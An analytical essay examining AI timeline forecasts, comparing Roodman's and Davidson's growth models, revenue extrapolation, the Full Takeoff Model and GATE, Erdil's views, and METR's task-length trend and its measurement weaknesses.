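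David Roodman concluded that the world economy is unstable over the long run and that a wide range of futures is credible. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), his technical paper, contrasts this instability in its abstract with the steady growth of industrial countries over the last century or so. Roodman thought AI was the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, but he did not adopt 2047, his model's median date for such an explosion, as a forecast of when AI would arrive. Epoch AI left his work out of its review of timelines because it contained no explicit forecast.

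Roodman's date of 2047 is close to Cotra's 2050, but the agreement adds very little to the case for her date. Roodman's calculation used no facts about AI, and 2047 is the year in which his equation gives an impossible answer.

### Davidson's check on Cotra's dates

Davidson (2021) considered Cotra's probabilities high for an extraordinary claim. If economists had strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, those reasons would rule out transformative AI this century, however cheap computation became. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* examines whether they had such reasons. It checks the plausibility of dates that Cotra had reached by a different method and does not try to set its own.

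He defined explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, roughly the pace in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. In a blog post on the work, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he gave the example of electrification, which happened in Britain and the United States between about 1880 and 1950 and would have taken seven years if growth had been ten times as fast.

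Economists who forecast growth to 2100 consider explosive growth next to impossible. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, by Christensen and colleagues (2018), the average forecast was for income per person to grow 2.1% a year. Every expert gave at least a 90% chance that the average rate would stay below 6%. The curves the survey's organisers fitted to the answers imply a chance of explosive growth far below 1%.

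Davidson examined the forecasting models behind this confidence. Some assume growth fluctuates around a fixed long-run average, which puts 30% growth more than 25 standard deviations from the mean. Others assume technology improves at a constant rate. Both kinds use data from after 1900, when income per person in the richest countries grew steadily at about 2% a year. The models' assumptions rule out explosive growth, much as Roodman's equation guarantees it, so the tiny probabilities they produce are not evidence that it is unlikely.

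The survey is better evidence, since experts could take anything they knew into account. Davidson called it the most compelling evidence on the economists' side. But the organisers showed participants only twentieth-century growth rates and did not ask about explosive growth or advanced AI. Participants rated their own expertise at six out of ten on average. The organisers also asked for average growth over the whole period, so an expert who expected explosive growth late in the century could still give an unremarkable answer. Seventy years of growth at 2% followed by ten at 30% average only about 5% a year.

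A simpler form of the objection is that no country has ever grown at close to 30% a year. Davidson replied that the same argument would have been wrong about earlier accelerations in growth. World growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

### What changes if machines can do the work

Davidson then took the models that economists use to explain steady growth and changed one assumption, letting AI replace human workers. In the usual version, extra machines add less and less output because there are only so many people to operate them. If machines can also do the operators' jobs, output becomes proportional to the stock of machines, *Y* = *AK*, where *K* is capital and *A* is the output from each unit of it. An economy that invests a fraction *s* of its output, and loses a fraction *δ* of its capital to wear each year, then grows at

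*sA* − *δ*

If an economy invests a quarter of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, growth of 30% a year requires each dollar of capital to produce $1.40 of output a year. If technology keeps raising this output per dollar of capital (*A*), growth keeps accelerating.

The same idea offers an explanation of past growth. For most of history, new ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, people in rich countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier, so extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth stopped accelerating. AI workers would restore this loop, because an economy can build more of them whenever it has more to invest.

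Davidson found several objections to this argument partly convincing. One came from Philippe Aghion and colleagues, whose model treats every task in the economy as essential, so growth is eventually limited by the tasks people cannot automate. Davidson gave the example of machines that make bread and cheese instantly, which do not speed up the supply of cheese sandwiches if someone still has to assemble each one by hand. He accepted that a few such tasks could prevent explosive growth, but he thought growth could rise a great deal before they became the limit, and that companies might reorganise their work to avoid them.

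The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in American data on productivity, wages and investment. He found no movement towards it in five of his seven tests. In the other two, the movement was so slow that simple extrapolation gave a date of around 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 as a result, but hardly changed it for the second half of the century. Nordhaus's data ended in 2014, and Davidson was unsure how much warning such broad statistics would give.

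### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson gave two probabilities for explosive growth by 2100. In the main text he put it above 10%, multiplying a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. In an appendix he gave his actual estimate as about 30%, and said that on another day it might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He thought a slowdown somewhat more likely, with about a 40% chance that growth in income per person falls below 1.5% a year.

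The appendix shows how much of the 30% came from forecasts of AI. Davidson estimated the probability that by 2080 AI could do any job a top-quality human worker can do remotely. He gave a weight of 0.7 to Cotra's framework, which he read as implying 50%, and 0.15 each to a survey of AI researchers (45%) and to his own earlier report on the history of comparable technologies (15%). The weighted average is 44%. If nearly all of his 30% depends on such AI, the two figures imply about a two-in-three chance that it would cause explosive growth.

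Cotra's framework is the largest input to Davidson's 30% estimate, so the estimate is not independent support for her dates. Davidson added an argument about economics that removes one reason for dismissing her forecast. Readers who never doubted it for that reason should barely change their views.

### Poor old data and slow recent growth

Nobody has good figures for world output before about 1500. Roodman tested how much this matters by moving all his data points to the top and then to the bottom of their uncertainty ranges, and Davidson reports that the median date of explosive growth moved by less than five years. Growth was certainly far slower in ancient times than now, and that alone is enough to produce an explosion in this kind of model. Dropping old data has more effect. The model still gives explosive growth by 2100 a better than even chance if the series begins in 1300, but not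 if it begins in 1600.

The poor data weaken the reasons for trusting the equation more. Davidson thought the true growth rate might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE, then risen slowly once around the Industrial Revolution, which would not support a law of steady acceleration. The best evidence for the law that does not depend on output figures comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE. Their ranking by technology in 1500 CE exactly matched their ranking by initial population, as expected if more people produce more ideas. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120, though Davidson notes that other differences, such as the supply of plants and animals suitable for farming, may explain part of the match.

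Recent growth is a bigger problem for the 2047 date, because world output since about 1970 has grown more slowly than Roodman's model implies. By 2019 the model's median growth rate was 7.1%, more than twice the actual rate. American income per person has grown at a steady 1.8% a year since 1870. Roodman's method treats the shortfall in world growth as a temporary fluctuation, after which growth returns to the model's curve.

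Davidson built a variant that starts from the actual growth rate and asks how much growth has changed, historically, each time output doubled. On average it rose by about 40%, which corresponds to a *B* of about 0.5 in the equation above. With that value, the equation roughly reproduces the medians of both models, and the current growth rate accounts for nearly all of the difference between them:

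| Growth rate in 2019 | Infinite output (equation) | 30% growth (equation) | 30% growth (published median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1%, from the long-run curve | 2047 | 2041 | 2043 (Roodman's model) |
| 3%, the approximate real rate | 2086 | 2079 | 2082 (Davidson's variant) |

The change also widens the 80% interval for the first year of explosive growth, from 2034 to 2065 in Roodman's model to 2035 to 2870 in Davidson's variant. When Davidson also put more weight on recent data, the median moved to 2093, with a 15% chance that explosive growth never occurs. He thought his variant was too sensitive to the slowdown and Roodman's model not sensitive enough, and said he did not take the precise numbers seriously.

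His main reply to the slowdown was that falling birth rates explain it and AI would reverse it. This is a good defence of the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, but it means the long-run curve cannot predict when that would happen. If acceleration stopped because output no longer produces more workers, the curve does not apply again until AI can replace workers, so a forecaster has to know when such AI will arrive before using the curve.

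### Extrapolating AI revenue

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group describes a projection that uses recent data on AI itself. It extends the revenue of the leading AI companies until that revenue makes up most of world output. In December 2025 the group put this revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1x annually, from data collected by Epoch AI. Reaching $100 trillion, roughly the present output of the world, requires a 5,000-fold increase, so the one-line formula gives

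log(5,000) / log(4.1) = 6.0 years

or around the end of 2031.

This date depends little on the starting figure. On the same trend, revenue would reach about $58 billion by October 2026. The table shows the date for that starting figure and for two higher ones assumed for comparison, each at three rates of later growth.

| Revenue in October 2026 | 4.1x a year | 3x a year | 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
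| $58 billion (on trend) | Early 2032 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2037 |
| $100 billion (assumed) | Mid-2031 | Early 2033 | Late 2036 |
| $140 billion (assumed) | Mid-2031 | Late 2032 | Early 2036 |

If revenue rose to more than twice the trend and then kept growing at 4.1x, the date would move forward by less than eight months. If growth fell to 2x, the date would be delayed by about five years. News that an AI company has beaten its revenue target therefore has little effect on the projected date unless it also changes the growth rate a forecaster expects for the next several years.

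The AI Futures Project admits there is "something silly" about the method, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. It replies that AI could be an exception because it can in principle do everything, so its market does not run out the way the telephone market does. This argument shows that growth could continue, but it does not show that growth will continue at 4.1x.

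Even a gradual slowdown in growth changes the projection substantially. At 4.1x a year, revenue doubles about twice a year. If the number of doublings falls by 10% each year, revenue reaches $100 trillion in about 2034 instead of 2031. If it falls by 20% each year, revenue levels off at about $23 trillion. These paths would be hard to distinguish from steady growth with only a few years of revenue data.

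The last year of the extrapolation is the hardest to believe. Revenue would be about $24 trillion at the end of 2030 and would rise by $76 trillion over the following year. Growth of 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, would add only about $30 trillion to a world economy of about $100 trillion. So either the economy would have to grow much faster than that, or AI companies would have to take over most existing spending within a year.

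The AI Futures Project calls the result "nonzero evidence" now that AI is a major industry, and gives the method some weight in its all-things-considered views, but does not state how much. It has two reasons for not relying on the method more. Revenue trends change often, so it would rather model the causes of AI progress, and it is unclear how much revenue would correspond to AGI. The choice of revenue threshold has a fairly small effect on the date, because revenue growing 4.1x a year would reach $10 trillion only 20 months before it reached $100 trillion. The harder problem is that a company can earn a great deal from AI that falls well short of AGI, or have AGI in its laboratory before earning much from it.

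### What growth data can rule out

Growth calculations are most useful for working out what growth rate a forecast requires. For AI companies to earn $100 trillion a year by the end of 2027, their revenue would have to grow about 71-fold in each of the two years from the end of 2025, which is implausible enough to reject the forecast. The same calculation is not evidence against a forecast that an AI company will automate its own programming by then, because this could happen before the rest of the economy has changed much.

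Davidson's report also tests the sceptical view. Someone confident that economics rules out transformative AI this century must either reject every growth model in which machines that replace workers cause explosive growth, or show that such machines will not arrive in time. Rejecting the models is difficult because they are small modifications of standard ones. Whether the machines will arrive in time is a question about AI, and past growth rates do not settle it.

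Forecasters cannot use growth data to determine when AI will arrive. Even if they could reliably predict when growth would reach 30%, they would not know how long before then the technology would appear. Davidson assumed that AI able to do any remote job would have to exist by 2080 to cause explosive growth by 2100, though he suspected that the real delay would be years, not decades. To predict when the technology will arrive, forecasters need a model of how AI improves. Later models, such as Epoch AI's GATE, combine this with a model of the economy.

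## Models that join compute growth to automation

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) combined Cotra's method with a model of economic growth. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, AI that can do part of people's work speeds up the research and investment that lead to AI that can do all of it.

Epoch AI wrote the model's code and built a website where readers can enter their own inputs (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). In March 2025, Epoch released its own model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which has a similar loop and models the economy more fully (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu et al., 2025, *GATE*).

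### How the loop works

Davidson follows one quantity, the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The model converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person does mentally or could do remotely, so even a plumber's job includes some. When AI does these tasks, world output rises, and so does the amount of research on chips and algorithms. More output pays for larger training runs, while more research makes chips cheaper and algorithms better. Effective compute then grows faster, and AI can do a larger share of tasks at the next step of the simulation.

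Partial automation raises output by more than the share of tasks automated. If AI takes over a fraction *x* of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). AI systems can also outproduce the people they replaced, but the tasks left to people limit the total gain. Davidson's best guess about that limit puts the maximum multiplier at 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters by 4 to 64. The same formulas apply to research. The full model lowers these maximums because some work needs machines and equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson called his figures for that constraint a "wild guess".

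To model investment, Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" to the value of AI once it could automate 6% of tasks. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap, and total spending on chips doubles about every three years. He called these assumptions "hacky" because the model does not represent anyone's reasons for investing.

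In the model, it takes about 12 years to get from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them with investment alone, and about five years once the loop is included. Davidson mainly wanted to estimate this interval, which he called takeoff speed, but the same calculation also gives an arrival date.

### The requirement and the gap

The requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's central value, 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, comes from Cotra's biological anchors. He raised her distribution tenfold because doing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy. He also lowered from 10% to 4% the probability that training would need more computation than evolution used.

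Davidson uses "effective FLOP gap" to mean the factor by which the requirement for full automation exceeds the requirement for 20%. His best guess was 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, which means that AI trained with 10^32 FLOP could do 20% of tasks. He thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

Davidson drew part of his evidence from language models. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more increases of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. He got a smaller estimate from data on brain size, in which a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. At that rate, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which he thought enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much training, or two orders of magnitude. Davidson admitted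 that this was a heroic extrapolation, and chose an estimate between the two figures.

Full automation arrives sooner if there is a wider gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. If full automation still requires 10^36 FLOP and the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to six, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^30 FLOP instead of 10^32. It therefore starts speeding up research earlier, although going from 20% to 100% takes longer.

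*GATE* also takes its requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP from Cotra. The share of tasks that AI can do starts at 10% and begins to rise when effective compute reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP. Each further tenfold increase automates about another 15% of tasks. The evidence for this gap of six orders of magnitude is weak, as the paper acknowledges. *GATE* cites sources, including Davidson's report, that expect AI to be capable of substantial automation within a decade, and calculates that ten years of growth at current rates would bring training runs to 10^30.5 FLOP. So one of the model's inputs is an earlier belief about when AI will begin to automate work.

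GATE also appears to use Cotra's compute requirement without adjusting it for algorithmic progress. Her estimate assumes 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. Epoch has measured algorithmic progress at 3.0x a year, which compounds to a factor of about 240 over five years. Adjusting for this would lower the requirement to about 10^34 FLOP and make the automation date earlier.

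### Investment in GATE

GATE calculates how fast spending grows instead of assuming it. The calculation uses a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker whose goal is to make people's consumption as valuable as possible over the coming decades. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories, and divides the chips between training AI and running it. A computer searches for the best plan. Chip production becomes much more expensive when it expands quickly, so the planner cannot buy full automation at once.

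In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much computation it takes to automate every task. Real investors lack this knowledge, and companies compete instead of following a common plan. The paper describes its setup as a benchmark with minimal market frictions, so a date from the standard version applies to an economy that invests about as well as it could.

An optional setting in GATE makes the planner uncertain whether automation will reach 100%. The planner then considers paths on which automation stalls earlier, and rules each one out when AI passes the point where it would have stalled. But GATE still assumes that the true path ends in full automation, so automation never stalls in the simulated world. The model guarantees that enough computation will automate everything, much as Roodman's equation guarantees an explosion. Its output can help estimate when full automation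 will happen, but is not evidence that it will.

### The dates and Crox's re-run

Davidson published two central estimates of when AI could automate every cognitive task. The median of 10,000 simulations was 2043, ten years before the date he gives for Cotra's model. A single run with his best guess for every input gave 2044. The AI Futures Project reports 2040 for the settings Davidson chose.

A further adjustment may explain the discrepancy. An AI can often make up for less training by working longer on each problem. For example, OpenAI found that generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. When Davidson included this trade-off, his best-guess date moved about five years earlier, to roughly 2039.

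The simulations gave a 10% chance of full automation by late 2029 and at least a 10% chance that it would not happen before 2100. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE, with its median inputs, gives a date of 2034.

John Crox's 2025 re-run kept the structure of Davidson's model but replaced its growth assumptions with Epoch's data, which raised the annual growth in effective compute from 3.6x to 10.7x. Astral Codex Ten reports that this moved the model's date from 2043 to 2030. The AI Futures Project likewise says that updated versions of the model give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

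| Model and inputs | Date of full automation or AGI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, best guess for every input | 2044 | Davidson |
| Full Takeoff Model, median of simulations | 2043 | Davidson |
| Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's settings | 2040 | AI Futures Project |
| GATE, median inputs | 2034 | AI Futures Project |
| Full Takeoff Model, Epoch's updated data | 2030 | Astral Codex Ten |

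Crox's correction to the growth inputs moved the date by 13 years. Davidson estimated that the loop, his main addition to Cotra's model, had moved it by about six. The one-line formula gives a date about ten years different when the same two growth rates are changed, so a reader could have found most of the effect of Crox's correction without simulating an economy. Only a very large change to the compute requirement has a similar effect. When Davidson lowered the median requirement by five orders of magnitude, from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to late 2033.

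Most measurements Davidson knew of had software efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years for the most general AI. He wrote that assuming faster progress would move his AGI forecast two to five years earlier. Epoch's figure of 3.0x a year is a doubling every seven or eight months, faster than any rate in the range he cited. Even after investors recognized AI's potential, he expected human investment to raise effective compute by only about 5x a year at first and less later, whereas measured growth was already twice that initial rate.

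The re-run tests the growth rates that Davidson largely inherited from Cotra. It provides little evidence about the loop, because AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have effects by the time Astral Codex Ten wrote about the result. Crox's data didn't settle the requirement or the gap either, so someone who accepts 2030 as the model's corrected date is still relying on Davidson's guesses for both.

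### What Davidson believed

Davidson did not adopt his model's output as it stood. For takeoff speed, he printed his own beliefs separately, after what he called an "eye-ball" adjustment:

| Chance that takeoff is at least this fast | Model (years) | Davidson's belief (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

The medians are almost the same, but his own distribution is wider at both ends. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, which his model rules out. He also expected takeoff generally to last about 30% longer than the model implied, since companies need time to gather data, deploy AI and move workers to new tasks. These adjustments largely offset each other near the median, so the medians are similar even though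 he did not fully trust the model. He wrote that his probabilities were "still massively in flux".

Davidson set no such column beside the arrival dates, but he did say that the research had raised his probability of AGI by 2060. He reasoned that even if AGI requires a very large amount of computation, AI that adds trillions of dollars to the economy, or noticeably speeds up research, might require much less. Once such AI exists, it helps developers build AGI. He concluded that avoiding AGI until after 2060 would probably take both a high requirement for AGI and a narrow gap between the two requirements. The model therefore changed his belief, but he drew a less specific conclusion from it than a median of 2043.

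He also used it to check whether the idea of a very slow takeoff is consistent. Suppose someone believes that AI will have an enormous economic impact decades before it reaches AGI, and that the requirement for AGI is not extremely high. The impact would attract investment and speed up research, which would rapidly enlarge training runs. With a moderate requirement, developers would then reach AGI within about ten years, which contradicts the belief that it would take decades. This argument depends much less on exact inputs than the forecast date of AGI does. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson focused on conclusions he thought would hold even for readers who rejected the framework.

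### GATE and Erdil's longer timelines

*GATE* describes its model as a way to simulate many possible scenarios. Users choose the inputs, such as a compute requirement anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, and compare the results to see which assumptions matter. The paper calls the release an initial step and warns that trying a range of inputs cannot make up for what the model's structure leaves out. It also says that users can "calibrate expectations" about the timeline of automation, so it does not disclaim forecasting altogether.

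Ege Erdil started the GATE project, built its first prototype and was central to developing its theory. A month after GATE's release, Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median estimate of about 20 years, or around 2045, for when AI could fully automate remote work. That is 11 years later than GATE's median inputs imply. The difference may be larger if both dates are for the same endpoint, because GATE's is the automation of every task in the economy, including tasks that can't be done remotely. Erdil pointed out that his estimate was still early by most people's standards, and that the economist William Nordhaus thought AI might need more than 100 years.

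Erdil also expects the economic effects to take longer. One week after announcing GATE, Epoch released *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a podcast episode in which he debated timelines with his GATE co-author Matthew Barnett. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median for economic growth above 5% a year in the United States as 2055 to 2060, at least ten years after his median for remote work. In Davidson's simulations, fast growth comes first. The world economy is already doubling every 8.4 years, or growing by more than 8% a year, five years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks. Davidson considered these growth figures too high because his model leaves out delays in deployment.

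Erdil gives several reasons for his long timelines. He knows of no trend that requires AI to automate everything within two or three years. He also doubts there will be a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing many more chips. And he expects companies that deploy AI agents widely to run into Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find easy, such as seeing and moving, are often the hardest to give to a machine.

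The first two reasons mainly respond to people who expect AI much sooner than GATE's date of 2034, which is nine years after its release. GATE's default inputs also make a software-only singularity unlikely. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. GATE starts from a similar figure but reduces it, because extra money buys less than a proportional amount of extra research. After this reduction, a steady series of doublings in spending yields fewer than half as many doublings in efficiency.

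Moravec's paradox is more of a problem for GATE's date. The model ranks every task on a single scale of difficulty, and a large enough training run can automate any of them. It doesn't distinguish between mental and physical work and has no input for data. The paper acknowledges that leaving out data could make its automation timelines too optimistic, especially for tasks that AI can learn only through physical experience.

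### When a modeller rejects the model's date

Erdil's position is consistent if GATE is a tool for exploring assumptions. The model gives 2034 with its default settings, and he can find it useful without agreeing with every default. Barnett and Erdil could work on the same model while disagreeing about timelines because they did not have to agree on its date. But if the defaults are only a starting point, 2034 is not a forecast by GATE's developers, and readers should not count it as expert opinion in addition to the model's calculation.

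The other explanation is that the model omits what Erdil thinks matters most. One test of the two explanations is whether he could reach his own date of 2045 by changing only the inputs. Raising the requirement to 10^41 FLOP, the top of GATE's range, would add 4.5 orders of magnitude. By the one-line formula, these would take another four years at growth of 10.7x a year, or eight at 3.6x, moving the date from 2034 to 2038 or 2042. Slower growth could add the years remaining to 2045, and a user can choose inputs that produce it. But Erdil's stated reason is that some kinds of work are hard for machines in a way that more computation may not overcome, and GATE has no input for that.

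GATE also omits a constraint that Erdil identified in earlier research. In 2024 he and David Schneider-Joseph found that the time needed to move data between chips can severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. With GATE's default inputs, better algorithms can reduce the computation needed for full automation by a factor of at most 10^4, and letting AI work longer on each task can reduce it by a factor of about 300. The largest training run would still need at least 10^30 physical FLOP, which is within that range. The GATE paper lists this finding as a limitation and says that it could make automation arrive earlier or later than the model suggests.

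Both explanations are partly right, but the omissions explain more of Erdil's disagreement with the date, though they don't show that his date is better. GATE also leaves out AI's effect on technology in general, which it notes may make its estimates of the economic impact too conservative, and Erdil's 20 years is a judgement that nobody can rerun with new data. Davidson's departures from his model are easier to assess because he wrote down what he thought was missing, which way each omission pushed the result, and roughly how far he had adjusted his estimate to compensate.

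## The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

Davidson's model and GATE both have to convert computing power into a share of work that AI can do, and the conversion is largely guesswork. METR measures AI's abilities more directly, by estimating how long a software task can be, in human working time, before AI systems usually fail at it. In March 2025 it found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when AI will complete tasks of any chosen length, without estimating how much computation a mind requires.

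### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. A longer one, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, is rated at eight hours. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For 21 tasks without such times, researchers estimated the length.

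Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Systems nearly always succeed at the shortest tasks and usually fail at the longest, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and METR picks the *h* and *k* that best fit each system's results. The probability of success is one-half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *k* determines how steep the curve is. The 80% time horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*k*).

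Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, about a tenth as long. This ratio corresponds to a *k* of about 0.6.

AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for 12 hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so the horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, the system succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

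### The series and its doubling times

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The 2025 paper fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this slope than in any single system's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every system's horizon, moving the line up without making it much steeper.

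In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number rated at eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these values for the old and new tasks, in minutes:

| System | Released | Old tasks | New tasks | Confidence interval (new tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
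| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

With the new tasks, the doubling time is 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for systems released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR did not run the new tasks on the oldest systems, so the 196-day figure uses their old values.

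Part of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for early systems and raised those for recent ones, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but acknowledges that its mix of difficulty is slightly different, so the two trends do not measure quite the same thing.

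On 3 March 2026, METR corrected its fitting method, which had included a penalty on steep curves that made all of them slightly too shallow. The error inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest systems and tended to lower those of the weakest. Removing the penalty cut recent values by up to 20%. By itself the correction should slow the trend a little, but METR has also added stronger systems since January. According to the writer Dror Poleg, METR's results file later listed doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

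On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At the start of September, the chart's log had no entries after that day, and several newer systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no published value. Until METR has longer tasks, the series cannot show whether the pace of early 2026 has continued.

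### How firm the measurements are

The time horizon estimates depend on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that largely determined the results for 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in nearly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but in none at tasks of two to four hours, and the curve fitted to its results gave a horizon of 59 minutes.

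The lengths of the longest tasks are also mostly estimates, because METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests how much such problems matter for Opus 4.6, the system with the longest horizon at the time. It finds that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are therefore likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best systems. A rough correction for this lowers the Opus 4.6 figure from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Excluding publicly available tasks instead lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, and doing both gives 5 hours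 20 minutes.

The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its record improves. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures at very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which extends it to longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon fell even as the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

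These errors have a fairly small effect on an extrapolated date, even though they look large. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours adds 1.2 doublings, or three and a half to seven and a half months for doubling times of 89 to 196 days.

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, argues that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. The choice of people clearly affects the level of the trend. On a set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. By a similar calculation, if all the task lengths were ten times too high, correcting them would make a forecast date 10 to 21 months later. The bias would matter more if it differed between short and long tasks, because it would then change the slope of the trend.

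### From 12 hours to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to tasks that take a human one month, which they counted as 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. They also cited an argument that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month for a task could write large applications and make scientific discoveries. Their central estimate for when AI could complete month-long tasks was mid-2029.

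Starting from Opus 4.6, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

A work-year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings. Counting from February 2026, the three doubling times give these dates:

| Trend fitted to systems released since | Doubling time | One work-month | One work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 (11 months) | November 2027 (22 months) |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 (16 months) | September 2028 (32 months) |
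| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 (24 months) | January 2030 (48 months) |

The choice of which systems to include shifts the forecast date for AI completing tasks that take a person a month of work by 13 months, and the date for tasks that take a year of work by 26 months. It isn't clear from the data which choice is right. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote that the recent speed-up may be a blip before growth returns to the old trend, that it may be a new steady pace, or that progress may keep accelerating. He thought forecasters should be very uncertain about which is true.

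Forecasters who are impressed by the faster pace may still not expect it to continue. *METR Time Horizons* estimates from the January data that task length is growing about 10x a year, or doubling every 110 days. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizable share of spending on computation and can no longer expand so quickly.

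*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of curve to METR's results and found that they matched about equally well. The horizon reaches 125 years of work between mid-2031 and late 2033 if growth is steadily exponential, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 if it is superexponential. *AI 2027* uses its own superexponential curve for the same kind of data.

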